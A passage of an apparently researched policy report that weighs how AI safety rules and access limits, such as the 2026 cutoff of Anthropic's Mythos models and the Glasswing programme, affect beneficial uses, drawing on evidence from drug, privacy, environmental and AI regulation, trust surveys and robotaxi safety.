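| More than 100 US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | No date set by 1 July |
| The European Union | Access to Mythos, offered days earlier | No date set by 1 July |

Most public users had to use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 for less than three weeks. Cybersecurity defenders outside the United States lost more, because in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of American organisations, although hackers can attack a bank in Spain as easily as one in Ohio. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that such limits shut out foreign AI safety institutes. Limits meant to protect the public therefore kept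 some safety testers from testing these models.

Commentators disagreed about who was to blame. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy expert Dean Ball, who called the order "cartoonish", and the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its product as a weapon. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

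Before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users went on paying after the models came back. Anthropic made several commitments to the government as well:

- designated agencies will test models that advance national security capabilities, along with their safeguards, before a broad release;
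- Anthropic will quickly report serious bypasses and share its threat reports before it publishes them;
- it will provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- it will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for bypasses. It would rate each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The June case would probably score low on the first measure, so an agreed scale might have led to a quick repair instead of a worldwide shutdown.

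Some of the damage could outlast the order. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Most of these projects must have started before June, so the shutdown didn't cause them, but it gave their supporters a new argument.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

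The results of Glasswing partly show how much defenders lose when they can't use a model like Mythos. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and it knew of 629 that they had patched.

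Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, was more critical. He counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the fixed share at less than 0.5% of all findings, though 217 out of 37,966 is closer to 0.6%. Dividing the 629 patches by the number of flaws Anthropic has reported gives about 12%. That figure is fairer to the maintainers, who can't repair a flaw nobody has told them about, but seven out of eight reported flaws still had no known patch.

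Recorded fixes are also falling further behind findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws and rated six as minor. They had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, some of them at the maintainers' request, so the 94.2% does not apply to everything maintainers receive.

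*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own product under the review. VulnCheck's count also leaves out what partners repair in their own products, which outsiders cannot see. The programme seems to have done better with those repairs. In May, Anthropic reported that a release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

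Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but exploitation would also be rare if defenders patched the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

Human attention was the bottleneck, both for checking findings and for writing repairs, and AI does not yet reliably remove it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, with the looser safeguards that vetted defenders get, to repair six serious and complex flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models rarely closed every route to attack without changing how the software behaved. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits to help open-source projects with repairs, among other things (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities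 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

Defenders outside the programme therefore lost less than the figure of 37,966 findings might suggest. When a partner repairs Linux or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no access to Mythos. But Microsoft will not examine the software that a Kenyan hospital wrote for itself. To secure that software, the hospital needs its own access to Mythos and someone with time to make the repairs.

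### Biologists in the queue

Biologists waited longer than cyber defenders for a similar arrangement. At the launch in June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to apply for access within weeks. In September it announced the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with filters that allow professional research, while the other safeguards stay on.

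Anthropic's own results suggest what researchers without access to Mythos 5.1 are missing. Anthropic asked the model to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets in the body, an early step towards many drugs. Nearly 50% of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. A team testing 100 designs would therefore get about 50 that work instead of 10 to 15. The actual loss is smaller, because teams without access can still use Opus 5 and specialised tools. Most drug candidates that work in the laboratory also fail before becoming medicines.

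For approved researchers, vetting removes most of the false positives that no classifier could remove, but it can also turn away an honest scientist or admit a dishonest one. Large companies have compliance departments to document who will use the model and why, while a small university laboratory may have only one overworked professor to do it. Access also depended on location: in September 2026, a tuberculosis laboratory in Kenya with a perfect safety record could not get Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for organisations abroad.

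## Do safety rules slow down beneficial uses?

Anthropic chose most of the limits that held up biologists in 2026, and it could loosen them within months. A law binds every company and usually takes much longer to change, so a badly designed one can do more damage to beneficial deployment. The best evidence on the downsides of such laws comes from laws on medicines, privacy and pollution, mostly in single countries or the EU during the first few years of a rule. Evidence on AI laws is thinner because most of them are new or have not yet taken effect.

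### Approving what harms, blocking what helps

A regulator who decides whether a company may sell a product can err by approving one that harms people or by blocking one that would have helped them.

When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims are visible and can sue or talk to journalists. The victims of a delay are much harder to see. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year and the regulator takes two extra years to approve it, 2,000 people die of their disease, and their families usually don't know that the drug existed. An official who is blamed only for harmful approvals therefore has a reason to ask for one more trial, even when it isn't worth the wait.

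Patients can sometimes draw attention to the harm of delaying a useful drug. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration and demanded faster access to experimental treatments. By 1992 the agency had a formal route for approving drugs for serious diseases on early evidence.

### What happened after thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Until then, an American drug maker had to show that a new drug was safe, and could normally start selling it if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. The amendments also required the maker to prove in controlled trials that the drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

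Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use this history to argue that regulation is a foundation of innovation. But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, because its reviewer Frances Kelsey was not satisfied with the evidence of safety. The disaster is a strong argument for safety reviews, but a weaker one for requiring proof that a drug works, which was the most expensive requirement Congress added.

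The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of that addition in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the decade before the amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier trends in drug sales to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them. He also found little sign that the drugs introduced afterwards worked better. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

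Critics disputed both halves of the calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the American law roughly halved the productivity of research, a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold decline.

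Peltzman's low estimate of the benefits looks weaker still. He inferred a drug's quality from how its sales held up as doctors gained experience with it, but doctors can't easily tell whether a drug works when many patients would recover without it. The FDA later reviewed more than 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 and found that nearly a third of them, which patients had been paying for for years, were ineffective.

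Britain's experience with the heart drug practolol shows that faster approval isn't always better. British doctors could prescribe it from 1970, and it damaged some patients' eyes so badly that the maker withdrew it a few years later. The United States never approved it, but American patients also waited years longer than British ones for several heart drugs that turned out to be valuable.

Some of the FDA's delay in approving drugs was unrelated to its standard of proof. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and it accepted deadlines in return. Its median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, according to figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

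### Counting both errors

People who argue about AI rules often appeal to one of two principles, one focused on the risk of regulating too little and the other on the risk of regulating too much. Under the precautionary principle, in the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious damage. Under the innovation principle, which a European industry group has promoted since 2013, lawmakers should fully assess how a rule would affect innovation.

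Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, shows that the weak forms of these principles are compatible, because both require the regulator to weigh the harm from allowing a dangerous technology against the harm from blocking a beneficial one. The strong forms are incompatible. The strong precautionary principle requires proof that a technology will do no damage before anyone may use it, while the strong innovation principle lets companies go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Each in effect treats one of the two errors as infinitely bad, so the other can never outweigh it.

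Kaivanto's model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to tell radar echoes from noise. Suppose a test gives each product a danger score. Harmless products score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, and individual scores scatter around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A larger d means a better test. Let r be the expected cost of blocking a harmless product divided by the expected cost of approving a harmful one, with each cost weighted by how common such products are. The regulator does best by blocking every product that scores above

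ln(r)/d + d/2

If the two errors do equal expected harm, r is 1 and the cut-off lies halfway between the averages. If approving a harmful product is 100 times worse than blocking a harmless one, r is 0.01, and with a poor test (d = 1) the cut-off is about −4.1. Almost every harmless product scores above that, so the regulator should block everything without waiting for better science, which is the weak precautionary principle. If blocking a harmless product is 100 times worse, the cut-off is 5.1 and the regulator should approve everything, which is the weak innovation principle. Between these extremes, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

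With a better test (d = 3) and the same fear of harm as in the first result, the cut-off is close to zero. About half of the harmless products now pass, and only about one harmful product in 800 does. Research on how to test AI systems can therefore reduce the number of harmless products a regulator blocks, even if the regulator stays just as cautious.

Regulatory sandboxes apply the same logic by letting a company try out a product on a limited number of users for a limited time while the regulator watches. An error then does little harm, and both sides learn how much harm errors can cause. The EU AI Act, the union's main law on AI, provides for at least one sandbox in every member state. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit specific applications and not the general-purpose models they are built on. A regulator can estimate the harm from a missed tumour, but nobody can list every use of a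 model that writes letters, repairs software and designs proteins.

### What Europe's privacy law did to start-ups and apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It covers AI systems that use personal data, though it isn't an AI law. Economists have studied its effects more carefully than those of any AI law.

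*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much more one group changed than the other, which removes any influence that affected both equally. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the monthly number of investment deals for EU companies fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The fall was larger when the investor was further from the company.

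| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals | Fall in money per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| The company's own country | 12.1% | 28.1% |

INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that early funding rounds in Europe fell by 34% relative to American ones after GDPR. It gives uncertainty as one possible cause, since national authorities could enforce the same law differently. Local investors are better placed to predict what their own authority will do.

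These figures probably overstate what Europe lost. If an American investor puts money into a company in Texas instead of one in Berlin, total investment worldwide is unchanged, but the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States. Suppose each region starts with 100 deals and ten move from the EU to the United States. The EU then has 18% fewer deals than the United States (90 against 110), although it lost only 10%. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, find that American investors did shift towards companies closer to home.

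A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), looked at products instead of money, tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one.

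The apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss mattered little. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. If developers could predict success perfectly, a higher cost of entry would have kept out only the failures. This is another example of the hidden error, because users don't notice the absence of apps that were never built.

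The GDPR applies to any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer lives, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the decline. Some other worldwide change in 2018 could still have contributed. Their best-known figure, a 32% loss to consumers, is a long-run estimate from an economic model and excludes any benefit people get from better privacy.

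Neither study shows how much beneficial deployment suffered, because both count every app equally, whether it is a game that sells its players' locations or an app that reminds patients to take their medicine.

### The firm with 49 employees

France offers an unusually clear test of how rules affect innovation, because many of its labour regulations begin when a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below this threshold were less likely to innovate than the general pattern would predict. Growth would have taken these companies over the threshold, and when demand for their exports rose, they responded with fewer new patents than other companies did.

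Using a model fitted to company data, one study estimated that labour regulations applying only to larger companies acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and cut innovation across the economy by about 5%. Companies mostly gave up small improvements but still pursued big ideas, which were worth the extra regulation that came with growth. These were labour rules with their own purposes, such as giving workers a voice. The finding matters for AI law because exemptions for small companies protect them but also give them a reason to stay small.

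### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

The business economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. Pollution is often waste, and a rule that forces managers to look for it may save them money. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes three versions of the argument. The weak version is that well-designed rules spur innovation. The strong version adds that this innovation often more than covers the cost of complying. The narrow version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose the method, spur more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

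Their review supports the weak version. In one study, companies raised research spending by 0.15% for each 1% rise in the cost of controlling pollution, and several others found more patents for environmental technology. But a rule can have this effect and still burden companies, because some of the new research may replace research they would rather have done.

The evidence for the strong version is much less favourable. Most studies of individual companies found that environmental rules reduced their performance. The most complete one, a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, found that the rules led to innovation that improved business results, but the gain was smaller than the direct cost of the rules. Performance may recover over time, since a study of 17 industries in Quebec found that productivity fell in the first year of stricter rules and more than recovered by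 the fourth.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, relies heavily on this literature to argue that safety rules need not slow AI down. Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as proof that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". One version of Abiri's article cites both Ambec and colleagues and a later paper for this claim, and another cites only the later paper. Neither source supports it. Ambec and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting, and their article is a literature review, whereas a meta-analysis would combine the numerical results of many studies.

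*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis of more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. It measures effects on productivity and competitiveness rather than innovation. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for single companies or industries.

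Abiri could have made a more modest case from the same papers. If the typical environmental rule has no detectable effect on competitiveness, people who predict that any safety rule will cripple an industry are wrong as well. His article acknowledges that badly designed rules do damage, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. But the early data he presents on AI regulation include a survey of investors in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, which is very weak evidence about AI.

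### What is known about AI laws

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many tools for education, hiring, public benefits and medicine, so the Act directly affects several of the main areas of beneficial deployment. Shopping assistants face few of these duties. That is reasonable, because a wrong diagnosis matters more than a bad product recommendation, but it means the public may pay for much of the compliance through its schools and hospitals.

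Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are forecasts. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues calculated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, used the Commission's figures to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years and a drop of almost 20% in AI investment. Renda's team objected that this applied the costs far too widely, since most AI systems are not high-risk and many companies already do some of what the Act requires.

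No one has been able to check these forecasts, because the duties for high-risk systems have never applied. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Companies may have held back products in anticipation, but evidence from the GDPR is a reason not to assume so. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the journal version of Jia, Jin and Wagman's work, found much weaker effects on investment in the two years between that law's adoption and its start.

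Some AI products reached Europeans late. Google's chatbot Bard arrived in the EU in July 2023, about two months after its release in most other countries. Meta paused its European launch of Meta AI in 2024 and began a limited one in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025. Google and Meta were dealing with privacy regulators, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, so these delays aren't evidence of the AI Act's effects. The delayed products were also general assistants, and nobody has measured what patients or pupils lost by waiting.

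ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's privacy regulator intervened. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used this rare natural experiment to compare Italian programmers with others in Europe. In their first study, of about 8,000 people, the Italians' output halved for two working days and then recovered as many found ways around the block. In a later version with over 36,000 people, experienced programmers did less routine work, but beginners briefly did more and better work. Four weeks is too short to show what a lasting restriction would do.

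The clearest example of an AI safety rule causing delay comes from China, which has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, according to Abiri, who mentions the case to show that China does regulate AI. He adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what documents to provide.

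American state laws are much narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state requirement of its kind, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

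Unlike the federal export-control order of June 2026, none of these three laws makes a developer wait for a licence before releasing a model. They also place no new duties on a clinic that uses a frontier model. Their direct effect on beneficial uses is therefore probably small, though nobody has measured it, and it could grow if developers delay releases to prepare for audits. The laws are also limited in what they can prevent, because they cover only catastrophic risks from a handful of companies. They will not stop a small company from selling a hospital a tool that misreads X-rays.

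### Scope, timing and certainty

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so the burden depends on how many customers share it. If a quality system costs €200,000, a company that sells a diagnostic tool to 1,000 hospitals can recover the cost by charging each one €200, but a company that sells a rare-disease tool to ten hospitals must charge each one €20,000. A broad rule can therefore most easily eliminate uses that the market already neglects. Exempting small companies is a poor solution because their tools can misdiagnose people just as badly, and the French evidence suggests that some companies would avoid growing to keep the exemption. Regulators could instead provide shared tests and standard documents, or accept checks that hospital suppliers already carry out under medical law. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch) favours this kind of approach, with low-cost procedural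 safeguards built on existing legal regimes.

When a rule applies matters as much as what it covers. Requiring approval before sale delays every product, including beneficial ones, while requiring incident reports delays none but lets some harm happen first. Approval makes sense for a drug that can injure a child for life. Incident reports and a power to withdraw the product are probably enough for a tutoring program whose errors a teacher can correct the next day. Where approval is necessary, hiring more reviewers can shorten the wait without lowering the standard, though the FDA's experience suggests that a deadline alone may make reviewers careless.

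A clear, strict rule can also burden companies less than a mild, unclear one. Foreign investors pulled back from Europe the most after the GDPR, and Chinese developers moved faster once the paperwork was standard. The Omnibus gives companies time to prepare, but they also learn from it that EU deadlines can move. A company that got its school-admissions software ready for August 2026 paid for the work 16 months before its rivals have to, and it has less reason to prepare early next time.

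## Does safety increase the use of AI, and do accidents set it back?

A safety rule that delays an AI product could still lead more people to use it eventually. The usual argument is that people and organisations adopt what they trust, and trust what is safe. If so, a company should gain users when it makes its AI safer and lose some after an accident. But people may use things they don't trust, and may trust things for reasons that have little to do with safety.

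The evidence on trust comes mostly from surveys and short experiments with individuals, while the evidence on accidents covers companies and whole industries over periods from a few months to several decades.

### Rising use, low trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Two thirds used AI regularly, which in this survey could mean once every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it, by relying on its output or giving it information. People who trusted AI more tended to use it more (a correlation of 0.48), so differences in trust go along with about a quarter of the variation in use (0.48² is 0.23). But the influence may partly run the other way, since someone who finds a chatbot useful has a reason to trust it.

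Changes over time fit the argument less well. The same research programme surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next two years, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while people in most of the 17 countries became less willing to rely on AI. Of the 27% of employees in the full survey who never used AI at work, 58% said that their work didn't need it or that it didn't help, and only 12% (about 3% of all employees) said that they didn't trust it.

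Americans show the same gap between use and trust. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though a change in the question may explain some of the rise. Forty percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good. About six in ten had little confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, although younger people use chatbots far more than older people do.

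According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but anxiety rose too.

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company 1.2 billion users in all. This roughly twelvefold rise, despite low trust, shows that people will use AI before they trust it. Trying a chatbot is free, and most of its mistakes do little harm. People also separate usefulness from safety. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% believed in AI's technical ability and 52% in its safety and ethics. More than half of employees said that AI had led them to make mistakes at work, and two thirds had relied on its output without checking it. Such use can be widespread without doing much good.

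### What assurances do in experiments

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% of people said that assurances, such as human oversight or monitoring of accuracy, would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Of the eight assurances listed, an independent check by a third party had the least support, at 74%. People can agree with such a statement without giving anything up, so experiments that force them to choose are better evidence.

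In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person chose six times between two visits whose features varied at random.

| Feature of the visit | Rise in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
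| AI better than a specialist (instead of worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist (same comparison) | 24.8 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data (instead of no information) | 11.9 |
| Approval by the FDA | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Approval clearly helped, though only about a third as much as excellent performance. Both visits in every pair used AI, so the experiment shows which medical AI people prefer, but not how many would refuse AI altogether if nobody had approved it.

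In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients were more willing to use the watch when the label mentioned a regulator's approval, high accuracy, a doctor's oversight or an advantage over usual care. Details of how the maker would manage safety problems made less difference. Patients seem to care much more about whether somebody competent has checked the device than about how it was checked.

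Outside medicine, assurances have had weaker effects. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified it, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. Neither statement had much effect on trust, and the overall effect on investment was close to zero, although the median investment was higher with the proof. News that the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust far more, even though one result is very weak evidence of an adviser's quality, weaker than a certification or proof.

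Warnings can also be ineffective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, tested labels on a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The stronger labels lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and hardly changed how much people followed the chatbot's advice. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that earlier studies of trust labels for AI had conflicting results, and cites a possible explanation, that labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy.

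Two experiments with real money come closer to measuring use. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people either a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or an AI-personalised one worth 35. To get the second, they had to hand over personal data, which might leak and cost them 30 coins. When people knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half chose the AI, the same share as when the loss came from a lottery with no privacy element. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, a range with the same 30% midpoint, 42% chose the AI if it used data on their preferences and 34% if it used their age, gender and income, compared with 56% for the lottery. A company might therefore gain users by measuring a risk and publishing the result, even before it reduces the risk.

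The other experiment tests Akerlof's argument that a market can fail when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions, such as whether an image showed skin cancer or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy led people to pick better systems but not to delegate more often, and they earned more unless nearly all of the systems were poor. When nine in ten were poor, full information about quality did increase delegation, but only to 58% of decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time.

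### Buyers who need proof

A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, whereas a student can try a chatbot in a minute. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, could not be sold without evidence that it was safe and accurate, whatever patients thought of AI. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients. From 2022 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid a national rate for such examinations.

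But approval does not guarantee use. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that only two kinds of AI procedure, for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease, had produced more than 10,000 insurance claims each by mid-2023. Many hospitals presumably had no way to get paid for the others, or saw no need for them.

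Public agencies and insurers can also insist on assurance. American federal agencies generally need a FedRAMP security authorisation before they use a cloud service, including AI that runs in the cloud. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. A hospital that can't insure a tool has a strong reason not to buy it, so an AI company that can satisfy insurers may gain customers that its rivals can't.

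*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification to help such buyers. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 creating a pilot programme for organisations that verify AI systems. But the paper acknowledges that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. Certification probably increases use most where someone with authority, such as a regulator or insurer, requires it.

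### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, California allowed two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, did not clearly tell officials about the dragging. Three weeks later the state's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi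 service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The woman's injury affected Cruise's deployment because a regulator could take the cars off the road. Passengers had little to do with this, since she wasn't one of them and people who felt safe inside the cars might have kept riding. Cruise's lack of candour made things worse, and an open account of the collision might have led to a shorter suspension.

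Waymo kept its permits and lost its main competitor. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. Waymo had also added cars and cities, and its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, was rich and patient, so its growth doesn't prove that passengers chose it for its safety.

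Waymo has made its safety record central to its case for expansion. According to company figures in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same result as a percentage. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

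The human figure in this comparison is an estimate. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates, adds an allowance for unreported crashes, and applies the resulting rate to its own mileage. A larger allowance makes Waymo look safer. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Loupia advises caution about the method for reasons like these.

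An independent study in July 2026 supported the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) notes that Austin was an exception to the good results. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

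Comparisons per mile also overstate how much safer it is to take a Waymo than to drive. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, so a Waymo trip puts almost two miles of traffic on the road for every mile the passenger travels. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would still have roughly 65% fewer per trip.

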